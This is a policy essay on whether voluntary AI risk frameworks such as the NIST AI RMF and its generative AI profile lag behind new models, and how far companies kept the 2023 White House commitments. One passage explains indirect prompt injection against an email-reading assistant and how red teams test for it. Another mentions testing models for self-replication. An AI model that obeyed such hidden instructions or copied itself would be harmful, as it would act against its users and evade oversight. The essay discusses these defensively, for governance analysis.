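# Voluntary AI Risk Frameworks, the Pace of Generative AI Releases, and the Options for Enforcement

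## What voluntary AI risk frameworks are and why they might fall behind

A voluntary AI risk framework is guidance or a public pledge on managing the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), with no legal penalty of its own for ignoring it. Some frameworks come from governments. The main American one is the AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published in January 2023. In July 2024, NIST added a companion document for generative AI, meaning models that produce text, images, code or other content. Other frameworks come from the companies that build the models, which have published their own safety rules and signed pledges with the White House, most recently an accord in September 2026.

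Skeptics of these frameworks tend to complain both that the guidance soon describes last year's systems, because developers release new models every few months, and that companies drop their promises when keeping them becomes expensive. These two failures need separate remedies. The first is *lag*, where a rule or guideline no longer covers what current systems do. The second is *non-compliance*, where the rule or guideline is adequate but companies do not follow it. A fine can correct non-compliance but not lag, and it may make lag more harmful, since a company that faces a penalty will put its effort into satisfying the old rule.

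### Frameworks, standards and binding rules

A technical standard is usually narrower than a framework. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025), a law-review article in favour of governing AI through private standards, describes standards as "commonly agreed-upon ways of doing something". Examples include the specification for the USB-C plug and a shared procedure for testing whether a product is reliable. Other standards, called management standards, set out how an organisation should run some part of its business, such as information security. Committees at standards development organisations usually write standards by consensus, and companies then choose whether to adopt them.

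Mueller and Yoo distinguish standards from the many lists of AI principles published over the past decade. A commitment to fairness or transparency gives an engineer very little guidance on what to build. Voluntary frameworks range from near-slogans to detailed procedures, and the difference matters when someone wants to check whether a company followed one.

A binding rule is a statute, regulation or official order that a company has a legal duty to follow. A voluntary document may have identical wording. In world trade law, for example, a "technical regulation" and a "standard" can both prescribe how a manufacturer labels a product. *Technical Regulations and Standards under the WTO Agreement* explains that compliance is mandatory only for the technical regulation. Legal scholars call binding rules *hard law*. They use *soft law* for measures that set real expectations but that governments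 cannot directly enforce, including guidelines, codes of conduct, private standards and certification schemes.

Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes how state legislatures increasingly point companies towards the AI RMF and similar documents. When a statute cites voluntary guidance, that guidance can acquire legal weight that its drafters never gave it.

US government documents since 29 September 2026 often use the term "super intelligence", or SI, because President Trump signed an order that day telling federal agencies to use it in place of "artificial intelligence". The order gives SI the existing US legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*), so the new name does not mean that a system surpasses humans.

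### What enforcement consists of

"Enforcement" is a loose word, and it helps to break it into four parts:

- a stated duty, precise enough that people can recognise a breach
- a way to detect breaches
- a body with the power to act on them
- a consequence that the company would rather avoid

A law can lack some of these. For example, a statute that imposes a duty but gives no inspector access to the company's records lacks a means of detection. A voluntary scheme can have all four without government help. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, gives an example from stem cell research in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). Scientists who want to publish in the top journals must demonstrate that they followed the field's agreed research standards. The standards state the duty, the demonstration serves as the check,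 and the editors can refuse the paper, which is a serious consequence for an academic.

Most soft law on AI has had nothing comparable. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI from around the world and assessed each against more than 100 criteria. About two-thirds offered no public mechanism to ensure that their promises were kept. The count dates from 2021, before the boom in generative AI. The lack of a public mechanism does not prove that anyone broke a promise, but it does mean that outsiders would have had little way of finding out.

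### The argument step by step

The case against relying on voluntary frameworks runs as follows:

1. Developers change their models faster than anyone can write guidance about them.
2. A company gains by releasing early, and precautions cost it time and money.
3. No outsider can check what the company does.
4. Nothing happens to a company that breaches the guidance.
5. So the guidance goes out of date, and companies ignore the parts that are still current.

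Step 1 supports the claim that frameworks fall behind, but has no bearing on whether companies keep their promises. Steps 2, 3 and 4 support the claim that companies won't comply, and they depend on one another. Commercial pressure alone is weak evidence of non-compliance, because companies keep many expensive promises when a customer or an insurer would notice a breach and leave. The pressure becomes decisive only if the company can break its promise without being noticed, or if nobody who notices can do anything about it.

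Turning a voluntary framework into law would therefore address only some of the steps. A penalty deals with step 4, and a right of inspection deals with step 3. Step 1 would be unchanged, and the pressure in step 2 would remain, though a large enough penalty can outweigh it.

The evidence for step 2 is mostly reasoning about incentives. Marchant observes in the Carnegie Council article that guidelines work best when every company has its own reasons to follow them, for instance because its products must connect with other companies' products. He thinks AI is a harder case because some guidelines would reduce profits, such as a rule against deploying ways to manipulate people. Mueller and Yoo, who favour voluntary standards, also concede that a standard that reduces discrimination by an algorithm imposes costs and may bring the company no immediate benefit. This reasoning doesn't show how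 often companies break their commitments, which would require checking the record of particular pledges.

### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call step 1 the *pacing problem*, which arises when a technology develops too quickly for laws and regulations to protect people from its effects. Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argued that AI was moving far faster than any traditional regulatory system could, and that many of its risks fell outside every existing agency's remit. He predicted no comprehensive regulation of AI for some time, unless there was a disaster. The European Union passed its AI Act in June 2024, about five years later, so he was too pessimistic about lawmakers in general, though not about their speed.

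Mueller and Yoo give two causes. First, an American agency that wants to make a rule must usually publish a draft, take comments, analyse the likely effects and consult other agencies. This can take years, and the agency may have to do it again to change the rule. Second, regulators do not work in the laboratories where the advances happen, so they often hear of them late. This second cause means that step 3 of the argument also contributes a little to lag, because if outsiders cannot see what companies are building, they will be slow to notice that their guidance no longer fits.

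The EU's AI Act fell behind the technology while it was still being drafted. Officials had spent more than a year on the draft, assuming that developers would build each system for a particular use. Then OpenAI released ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot that passed a hundred million users within two months, and lawmakers had to rework the draft.

The other example concerns compute thresholds, which impose duties on a developer once training a model takes more than a set amount of calculation. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if its training took at least 10²⁵ floating point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. A California bill, SB 1047, would have set the threshold at 10²⁶, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. By the following January, the Chinese developer DeepSeek had released R1, a model that reportedly matched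 advanced Western systems with considerably less training compute. A threshold can still catch the largest models, and the bill allowed for amendments, so commentators may have overstated the problem when they said its threshold would have been obsolete before it took effect. But a capable model that falls below the threshold is a clear example of lag.

Both examples concern binding rules. The pacing problem began as a complaint about statutes and agencies, and defenders of voluntary guidance have used it for years as their best argument. Critics who now apply it to voluntary frameworks have to show that the guidance becomes outdated at least as fast as a statute would.

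### The soft-law reply

Defenders answer that people can revise guidance without passing a law. Marchant lists several advantages of soft law: an organisation can adopt or amend it without official rulemaking, several bodies can try different approaches at the same time, no statute limits which risks they may address, and their documents can apply across borders. Hard law can also take a very long time. In 2021, Marchant recalled discussions he had attended 15 years earlier in which some participants insisted that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, and the United States still had no law specific to it.

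The reply is sound, but it shows only that revision can be quick, not that anyone will do it quickly. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a large professional society, launched an initiative on the ethics of autonomous systems in 2016, and Marchant reported that its fourteen planned standards were due by the end of 2021. That schedule allowed five years for documents that no legislature had to approve. Mueller and Yoo acknowledge that standards bodies recreate some of the delays of government, because they too want to hear from everyone affected, and each added participant makes agreement harder.

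Setting standards too early also carries risks. In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization, backed by many governments, planned an elaborate architecture for computer networks in advance. It lost out to the simpler protocols of the Internet Engineering Task Force, whose engineers wanted to see working software before they approved anything. Mueller and Yoo conclude that a standard written ahead of the technology may give only an illusion of safety. This is a difficulty for AI because the people most worried about the risks want precautions in place before dangerous capabilities arrive.

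Drafters of voluntary frameworks, like legislators, also face a trade-off between the two failures, because wording that reduces lag can make non-compliance harder to prove. Mueller and Yoo note that detailed specifications go out of date sooner. Broad wording lasts longer, but Marchant counts vagueness among the chief weaknesses of soft law because it makes compliance hard to measure. A guideline to "manage risks appropriately," for example, would not become obsolete, but it would be very hard to show that a company had broken it.

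Marchant calls enforcement the "Achilles' heel" of soft law. Responsible companies take part, others stay away, and some use a code of conduct as whitewash. He proposes indirect enforcement. Insurers could refuse liability cover to a company without a proper risk programme, funders could attach conditions to grants, and business partners could require certification. These arrangements supply the missing body and consequence described above, but they supply detection only if the insurer or certifier can examine the company's internal practices.

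### Whether voluntary rules should come first

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, put the critics' position to NIST in February 2024, while the agency was preparing its guidance on generative AI. *CAP Comment Recommends Key Risk Mitigation Strategies* (2024) argues that voluntary frameworks are not a sufficient substitute for regulation and legislation. It warns that companies were deploying generative AI so fast that the safety features that would normally develop over time did not yet exist. But it accepts that a document like the AI RMF can be a first step, because AI legislation faced "an uphill battle" in the United States.

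Mueller and Yoo make the strongest case for starting with voluntary rules. They call private standards a "second-best" approach, as Marchant does, but warn against rejecting them for falling short of an ideal that no government could deliver. The realistic alternative is a slow regulator with too few experts, at a time when a new PhD in AI can earn as much as $800,000 in the private sector. Developers have seen how their systems fail and can test which precautions work. If several voluntary approaches compete, a bad one does less damage than a bad statute, which binds everyone until the legislature amends it.

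Voluntary frameworks rely partly on existing law to deal with non-compliance. A lender that uses AI must still obey anti-discrimination rules. A developer may be sued for negligence, and following a recognised standard can help show that it acted reasonably. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, can pursue a company that misrepresents its adherence to a standard. This gives public commitments some force, but does not affect companies that make none.

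Their evidence is weakest where it draws on the history of the internet. Companies had an incentive to adopt network standards because a computer that ignored them could not communicate with the others, but they have no such incentive to adopt a standard for testing whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, also object on principle. They agree that legislatures struggle to turn legal requirements into technical ones, but they see a "democratic deficit" in leaving industry to write the standards, since decisions about acceptable risk involve values that the public should settle.

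Much then depends on the other pressure Mueller and Yoo invoke, the threat of regulation. They argue that companies will adopt stricter voluntary rules to head off harsher official ones. This requires a credible threat, and the threat of federal regulation has not looked especially credible. At the launch of the September 2026 accord, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. A company that believed him would have less reason to volunteer for anything expensive, unless it expected a state government or the European Union to impose rules.

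## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and its generative AI profile

The AI RMF is a general procedure for managing the risks of an AI system. Any organisation can use it, whether it builds its own systems or buys them, for anything from a chatbot to software that sorts job applications. It sets no limits on what a model may do and contains no test that a model has to pass. Instead, NIST divides the work into four functions:

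- Govern: managers decide who is responsible for AI risk, which laws apply and how much risk the organisation will accept.
- Map: staff work out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong in that setting.
- Measure: they test the system for those risks, and write down any risk that they cannot measure.
- Manage: they decide how to respond to each risk. They may reduce it, accept it or withdraw the system, and they keep monitoring after release.

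NIST divides each function into numbered outcomes called subcategories. Under Manage 2.4, for instance, the organisation has working ways to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate" a system whose behaviour doesn't match its intended use. The AI RMF lets the company choose how to achieve each outcome. NIST suggests methods in separate documents called profiles, which adapt the framework to a particular technology or setting.

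NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), better known as the Generative AI Profile, applies the framework to generative AI. It covers 12 risks, seven of which concern what a model produces: confident falsehoods (which NIST calls "confabulation"), violent or hateful material, sexual abuse imagery, biased output, disinformation, copied work, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The other five are privacy, information security, environmental impact, users' unhealthy reliance on a system, and unchecked components from outside suppliers.

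NIST suggests 212 actions to deal with these risks: 58 under Govern, 39 under Map, 72 under Measure and 43 under Manage. Some summaries give a much higher number, such as the "over 400" in Davis Wright Tremaine's *Latest NIST Guidance Identifies Generative AI Risks and Corresponding Mitigation Strategies* (2024), a law firm's guide. That figure probably comes from the longer draft of April 2024. The 212 actions fall under 49 subcategories. NIST left the remaining subcategories for possible later revisions because its working group had looked at only four topics: governance, testing before deployment, disclosure of incidents, and content provenance (tracing where a text or image came from).

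### One risk through all four functions

The profile's section on information security covers both the use of models in attacks and attacks on the models themselves. Criminals can use a model to attack other people's computers, by having it find weaknesses in software or write malicious code. They can also attack the model, for example through *prompt injection*. In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them as though its user had typed them.

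Suppose a company is building an assistant to read customers' emails and draft replies. Under Govern, NIST suggests writing a test plan and a response policy before developing a highly capable model, and planning how to halt development if the risk becomes unacceptable. Under Map, the company should arrange "regular adversarial testing to identify vulnerabilities and potential manipulation or misuse". At this stage, staff would notice that anyone can attempt a prompt injection by emailing the assistant.

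Under Measure, a red team (people who deliberately try to make a system fail) would send the assistant emails with hidden instructions and record how often it obeyed. The company would also track how quickly it fixed the problems found in its security tests. Under Manage, it should set "specific criteria that warrants the deactivation of GAI systems" (GAI means generative AI). If an attack succeeded after release, staff would report it to whoever was responsible for risk and then review their own response.

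These steps are sensible and would probably make a company's product safer. But if the assistant still obeyed 3% of the hidden instructions, the profile has no threshold for deciding whether that is too many. NIST leaves the criteria to each company's own tolerance for risk, so one company could withdraw the assistant and another could release it, and both would have followed the guidance. This part of the guidance can't be enforced because it doesn't set a duty precise enough for people to recognise a breach.

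The profile covers some risks in much less detail than information security. NIST labels only four actions as relevant to environmental impact, all of them under Measure. It advises companies to estimate their energy and water use but doesn't say what to do if the estimate is alarming. No Map action is labelled for confabulation, although two labelled for information integrity address the related topics of accuracy and fact-checking.

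### From ChatGPT to the 2.0 draft

NIST published the AI RMF 57 days after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and had written nearly all of it before chatbots became widely used. The rest of the chronology shows how long NIST took to catch up.

| Date | Event | Days since ChatGPT | Examples of models released before the next event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | 0 | – |
| 26 January 2023 | NIST publishes the AI RMF | 57 | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
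| 30 October 2023 | President Biden signs Executive Order 14110 | 334 | Claude 3 Opus (March 2024) |
| 29 April 2024 | NIST releases the draft profile | 516 | GPT-4o (May 2024) |
| 26 July 2024 | NIST publishes the final profile | 604 | o1-preview (September 2024) |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump revokes the order | 782 | Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) |
| 23 July 2025 | The White House publishes its AI Action Plan | 966 | GPT-5 (August 2025), Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
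| 9 December 2026 | NIST releases the draft SI Risk Management Framework 2.0 | 1,470 | – |

Most of the delay before the final profile came before the president asked NIST to write one. Executive Order 14110 gave NIST 270 days to write a companion to the AI RMF for generative AI, and the agency published it on the 270th day. In that time, according to NIST's *Develop a companion resource to the AI Risk Management Framework*, staff combined a public working group's ideas with responses to a request for information, then took comments on a draft. Few American agencies could make a binding rule in nine months. NIST's speed supports Marchant's claim that governments can issue soft law quickly, at least when a president sets a deadline.

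The profile also remained available after Trump revoked the order behind it, 178 days after the final version appeared, and companies were still free to follow or ignore it. A regulation based on the same order would have been much more vulnerable to the revocation.

The AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed NIST to revise the AI RMF by removing references to misinformation, diversity, equity and inclusion, and climate change, for reasons that had little to do with new technology. Applied to the profile, the same instruction would affect at least three of the twelve risks: information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impact. Such a revision can make a document newer without bringing it closer to current technology. If the deleted risks are real, the revision also creates a new gap in the document's coverage.

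The plan also affected NIST's work in ways that are easier to connect with current systems. It prompted a May 2026 workshop on managing AI incidents, with more than 400 participants. NIST published the findings in November and summarises them in *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026). They identify a need to update the agency's incident response guidelines and to explore new resources for model developers.

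On 9 December 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the SI Risk Management Framework 2.0, the successor to the AI RMF, and asked for public comments. The new name follows Trump's September order on terminology. The illustration accompanying the announcement still shows the four functions. NIST is not a regulator, so something else, such as a statute or a contract, would have to make the framework binding.

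Version 1.0 remains the latest finished edition. NIST took 88 days to turn the draft profile into the final one. At that speed, it would finish version 2.0 in early March 2027, but the 2024 team had a presidential deadline.

### Days and doublings

The final profile came out 604 days after ChatGPT's release, and the 2.0 draft came out 866 days after the final profile. A measure of how much the technology changed in the meantime would help in judging whether those gaps are long.

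METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, publishes the best-known one. A model's *time horizon* is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model completes on half of its attempts. METR used to estimate that the horizons of leading models doubled every seven months. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), it estimated a doubling about every 3.6 months, or tenfold growth each year. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on METR's data, had reported the same rate early in 2026. The commentary predicted that growth would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, but by November there was little sign of a slowdown.

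If horizons double every *d* months, they grow by a factor of 2^(m/d) over *m* months. For the two gaps, this gives:

| Interval | Length | Growth at one doubling per 7 months | Growth at one doubling per 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT to final profile | 604 days (19.8 months) | 7-fold | 46-fold |
| Final profile to 2.0 draft | 866 days (28.5 months) | 17-fold | 240-fold |

The slower rate fits the first interval better. METR measured about 36 seconds for GPT-3.5, the model family behind the original ChatGPT, and about 4 minutes, roughly seven times as long, for Claude 3 Opus, which Anthropic released a few months before the final profile. The faster rate is closer for the second interval, since the best public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026, although METR had moved to newer and harder tasks by then.

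At the current pace, NIST would have to issue a new edition about every 110 days to keep up with each doubling. Its fastest step so far, from draft to final profile, took 88 days. No public agency that takes comments seriously could keep up that schedule for long, and neither could a standards committee or a legislature.

But the calculation is much less informative than it looks, because METR's tasks mostly involve software. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* criticizes people for posting the results as though they measured AI in general and its power to replace office workers. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where models are easier to train because a computer can check the answers. It warns that progress elsewhere may not have sped up as much. Several risks in the profile, such as fake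 nude photographs and leaked medical histories, have little connection with long programming tasks and don't require a model with a 27-hour time horizon.

There is also no reason to think that guidance becomes 240 times more outdated when time horizons grow 240-fold. The suggestion to test a system for prompt injection is as useful for a model that can work for a day as for one that can work for four minutes. Guidance becomes outdated when systems start doing different kinds of things, and a growth rate cannot show when that happens. Finding out requires reading the guidance and comparing it with the systems.

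### Whether a procedure ages more slowly

Defenders of the AI RMF can argue that a procedure is less likely to become outdated than a numerical limit, because an instruction to work out what a system could do and then test for it doesn't depend on a number. A compute threshold can miss a capable model trained with less compute, as DeepSeek's R1 showed.

Some evidence supports this. The four functions have lasted almost four years, and NIST evidently still finds them useful. Outsiders seem to agree. NIST asked for comments on whether its frameworks needed extensions for *agents*, AI systems that act on their own in pursuit of a goal. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviewed the replies and found that the most common position was to extend the existing documents rather than start again. Those taking this view included Amazon, Microsoft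 and CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

This evidence is weaker than it might seem, because a company that has already organised its compliance work around the AI RMF would prefer an add-on even if a new framework were better for everyone else. Respondents also concede that the current documents need something extra for agents, which amounts to admitting that the documents have fallen behind.

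The phrase "autonomous agents" appears only once in the profile's 212 actions, in a list of security threats that companies should assess, alongside reverse engineering and model theft. NIST was treating agents as a threat to a company's system. No action deals specifically with a company's own system acting as an agent, including which accounts it may use, how much money it may spend, and when it must stop and ask a person.

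More than thirty of the actions, by contrast, mention provenance. Even actions that could have been useful for agents tend to focus on it. One is to observe how a system interacts with external networks, which would be excellent advice for an agent with internet access, but the action applies "particularly where content provenance might be compromised". Another is to record when people override a system's decisions, to find out whether the overrides relate to provenance. This emphasis reflects the working group's four topics. It made sense in 2024, when most users knew generative AI as a tool for producing text and images.

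The parent framework fills some of the gaps with subcategories on human oversight (Map 3.5) and on monitoring a system's behaviour in use (Measure 2.4), which companies can apply to agents today. The profile has no suggested actions under either one. A diligent safety team could work out what these subcategories require of an agent that runs unattended for hours, but a team with that expertise may not have needed the profile.

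NIST added to the lag by choosing to limit the profile to risks for which there was already evidence and to leave out "speculative risks that may potentially arise in more advanced, future GAI systems". This choice is defensible because advice about systems that do not exist yet can easily be wrong, as Mueller and Yoo argue about standards. But a new risk has to appear, attract research and wait for the next revision before it enters the document. OpenAI released Operator, an agent that could use a web browser by itself, in January 2025, six months after the final profile. The replies to NIST's questions about agents date from March 2026.

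The profile's factual claims can also go out of date. On biological weapons, NIST reported research in which language models gave "minimal assistance beyond traditional search engine queries", and noted that this applied to the models of the time. More than two years later, NIST was still asking for help with measuring such assistance. Its late-November call for comments, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), concerns how to test for *uplift*, the extra ability that people gain by using a model. A company that based its view of biological risk on the 2024 text would be relying on studies of models no longer considered advanced.

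A more basic problem is that a method is only as good as its tests, and tests go out of date even if the advice to measure risk does not. METR's *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons took people eight hours or less, so METR had to build longer ones as models improved. NIST itself warned in 2024 that current tests might be inadequate or fail to match real conditions. It gave the example of professional licensing exams, which people had used to show off what chatbots could do but which don't establish that a chatbot is reliable in that profession.

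The AI RMF calls for a methodology for testing and evaluating AI systems. NIST released a draft of one, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, in August 2026, more than three and a half years after the AI RMF. Companies could use others' methods in the meantime, but the delay suggests that working out the detailed procedures is the slow part of developing a process framework.

So the defence holds for the AI RMF's outline but not for much of the profile. The outline lasts because it is so general, but its generality also lets two companies make opposite decisions about the same 3% failure rate and both claim to follow the outline.

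### What NIST did between editions

It would be unfair to count the 866 days between the final profile and the 2.0 draft as a period in which NIST did nothing. The agency had started to address newer systems in separate documents:

- In December 2025, Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, released a preliminary draft that applies NIST's general cybersecurity framework to AI.
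- In early 2026, NIST was taking comments for an AI Agent Standards Initiative. The law firm Pillsbury told clients that this reflected growing federal interest in how agents identify themselves, connect with other systems and stay secure.
- In November 2026, a draft from NIST (2026) set out a classification of attacks on agents and ways to reduce the damage, with comments due by 18 December.

NIST also published voluntary practices for handling agent incidents in October 2026, together with two security agencies.

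This record helps the case for soft law, because no legislature had to vote on any of it. But all three items on the list were drafts or requests for comment. A company that wants to manage the risks of an agent in December 2026 has to combine a 2023 framework, a 2024 profile and a collection of newer papers, some of which may change. Large developers can hire people to do that, but a hospital or school district that has bought an agent probably can't.

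NIST seems aware that its usual methods are slow. In July 2026 it released the first document from a pilot project called Zero Drafts, which ANSI's *NIST Seeks Public Comments on Initial Zero Draft for AI Documentation* (2026) describes as an attempt to accelerate AI standards. NIST staff collect opinions and write a thorough draft, then hand it to a standards body. The first draft concerns the public documentation of models and datasets, and its comment period ran until mid-September. After further rounds of comment, the standards body still has to go through its own process, so any time saved comes from the early stages.

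### Evidence on adoption and harm

Lag would matter less if companies ignored the framework anyway, but it is hard to establish how many follow it. NIST tells organisations to choose the actions that suit them, and says that some will not apply to everyone. A bank that has adopted 150 of the 212 actions and a start-up that has put "aligned with NIST" on its website could both answer "yes" when a survey asks whether they follow the framework. An adoption percentage therefore means very little unless the surveyors explain what they counted.

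The better evidence is indirect. The companies that asked NIST to extend the AI RMF to agents clearly know the framework and want to keep it. Several state laws give companies a legal reason to follow it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, lists evaluating industry adoption of the AI RMF among its projects, so at least some outsiders have tried to find out how widely it is used. This evidence makes it likely that the framework has influenced how large organisations write their policies, but it does not establish that they test more thoroughly or have ever held back a product because of test results.

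Showing that the framework reduces harm would require stronger evidence. A researcher would need to compare incidents at companies that follow the framework with those at similar companies that do not, and account for the likelihood that careful companies adopt more frameworks and also have fewer accidents. That comparison needs reliable counts of incidents, but when NIST wrote the profile, it noted that no formal channels existed for reporting them. Public databases set their own criteria for what to include, and some relied on the amount of media coverage. A fall in recorded incidents could therefore mean either that AI had become safer or that the media were covering incidents less.

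## The 2023 White House commitments and how far companies kept them

The commitments that the Biden White House obtained from AI companies in 2023 are easier to check than compliance with the NIST framework, which no company signs, because the list of signatories is public and the text is short. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compares the behaviour of all 16 signatories with what they committed to.

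Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Apple followed in July 2024. The full text of the commitments is in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023).

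| Commitment | What the companies promised | What the White House left undefined |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-teaming | Test major new models, using their own staff and outside experts | How much testing is enough, and what result should stop a release |
| 2. Information sharing | Work towards sharing information about risks with governments and other companies | Which information, and how often |
| 3. Model weight security | Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders | How skilled a thief the defences should stop |
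| 4. Third-party reporting | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Which weaknesses qualify |
| 5. Watermarking and provenance | Help people recognise AI-generated audio and images | When the tools must be ready |
| 6. Public reporting | Publish the capabilities, limitations and suitable uses of major models | How detailed the reports must be |
| 7. Research on societal risks | Prioritise research on bias, discrimination and privacy | How much research makes it a priority |
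| 8. Society's greatest challenges | Support AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change | How much support is enough |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run a copy of the model without the restrictions the company places on its own service.

The commitments had no deadlines, inspections or penalties. The White House described them as "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". The companies intended to keep the commitments until regulations on substantially the same issues came into force, but the White House didn't specify whose regulations would count.

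It is also unclear which models the commitments cover. In the July text, promises about particular models apply only to models more powerful than "the current industry frontier", which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. If "current" means July 2023, the promises cover almost every leading model since then. If it means the day of each release, a company whose models never surpass the frontier doesn't have to red-team them. Wang and colleagues note that for the September signatories, the White House changed the test to models more powerful than the company's own best.

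The watermarking promise has a similar gap. It covers only systems that a company introduces after developing a watermark, and it sets no deadline for developing one.

However, the commitments lag less than NIST's generative AI profile does. The red-teaming commitment lists specific things to test, including what happens when a model uses tools and whether it can copy itself. These questions are central to agents, and the White House text included them a year before NIST published its profile, which barely mentions agents.

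### How the scoring worked

Most of the commitments don't specify what counts as meeting them, so Wang and colleagues set their own criteria. They turned each of 30 excerpts from the text into a yes-or-no question, which they call an indicator. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety teams, advances safety research, advances privacy, and protects children.

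They then looked for evidence in the companies' own publications, including technical reports, blog posts and usage policies. To find documents they had missed, they searched for each company and indicator with Perplexity, an AI search tool, and reviewed the results themselves. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis, and set a cutoff at the end of 2024. For indicators about a particular model, they used the company's flagship at that date.

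Two researchers independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%, and the whole team settled the rest. Two people scoring by coin toss would agree about half the time, so the scores involved a good deal of judgement.

A company's overall score is the share of the 30 indicators it satisfied, and its score on each commitment is the share of that commitment's indicators it satisfied. Every indicator counts equally, so public reporting, which has seven indicators, affects the overall score much more than third-party reporting, which has two.

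Google's score for model weight security shows how this works. There are three indicators:

- Cybersecurity practices for model weights: no point, because the researchers found nothing about how Google secured the weights of its Gemini models.
- A programme to detect insider threats: no point, because they found no clear sign of one in relation to Gemini.
- Access to weights only for staff who need it: one point, because Google describes access controls that admit only staff with a business need.

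Google therefore scored one out of three, or 33%. That one point is debatable, because the researchers' explanation for it doesn't mention model weights. They denied Cohere the same point even though it had stated that only authorised employees who needed access could reach its cloud infrastructure and other sensitive tools, on the grounds that infrastructure is not the same as model weights.

### The scores

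The average overall score was 53.3% in the version that Wang and colleagues published in conference proceedings in October 2025. The percentages below come from that version. A longer version gives an average of 52.3%, and its higher scores for Anthropic, Google and Microsoft don't match its own point-by-point tables.

| Company | Signed | Overall score | Model weight security |
|---|---|---|---|
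| OpenAI | July 2023 | 83.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 80.0% | 2 of 3 |
| Google | July 2023 | 76.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 73.3% | 2 of 3 |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 66.7% | 1 of 3 |
| Meta | July 2023 | 66.7% | 0 |
| IBM | September 2023 | 53.3% | 0 |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 50.0% | 0 |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 43.3% | 0 |
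| Adobe | September 2023 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Palantir | September 2023 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 36.7% | 0 |
| Apple | July 2024 | 13.3% | 0 |

Model weight security had the lowest average score of the eight commitments, at 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Palantir is counted among the 11, but the detailed table in the longer version gives it the full three points by default because it isn't known to develop frontier models. With those points, the average would be 23%, and Palantir's overall score would rise to 46.7%.

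Watermarking had the highest average score, at 92%, because companies whose flagship models don't produce audio or images automatically received all four points. Four of Inflection's 11 points came this way. Excluding the watermarking indicators for these companies lowers Inflection's score from 37% to 27% and Anthropic's from 80% to 77%.

Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for red-teaming every kind of risk on the White House's list. Google lost it over tool use, Microsoft over self-replication, and Amazon and Meta over both. Companies were least likely to show that they had tested for these two risks, which later became important for agents. The White House had listed both before then, but most signatories gave no sign of following its guidance in full.

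### What a zero means

A zero means that the researchers did not find enough public evidence. The company may have done nothing, acted without disclosing it, or published something the researchers considered inadequate. IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia all published safety evaluations but scored zero for them because the results didn't cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have kept promises without publishing the evidence. They still mark companies down for not disclosing it, because the commitments were public and prominent and the companies had spoken in favour of transparency. They add that most companies could publish more without harming their finances, reputation or security. Using only companies' own documents also lets each company control its score. These are good reasons to want more disclosure, but they don't show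 that a company that failed to disclose broke its promise.

A score of zero is more informative for some commitments than for others, and least informative for model weight security. It is very hard to believe that Google trained Gemini without any cybersecurity for the weights, and companies have a sensible reason not to describe their defences to potential thieves. At least one company satisfied each of the three indicators, so some disclosure is possible, but the headline figure of 17% is poor evidence of how well companies guard their models.

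A lack of public evidence is a stronger sign of non-compliance for third-party reporting, where the average score was 34% and eight companies scored zero. A reward for reporting flaws works only if people know about it, so a company that has one would normally advertise it. However, the scoring was too harsh on some of the other companies. The White House let companies either set up new rewards or add AI systems to an existing programme, but Wang and colleagues scored these as two separate indicators. Google, Amazon, Meta and Adobe each extended an existing programme and got only half marks, although the commitment required only one of the two. If either option is enough, half of the signatories kept this commitment, at least on paper.

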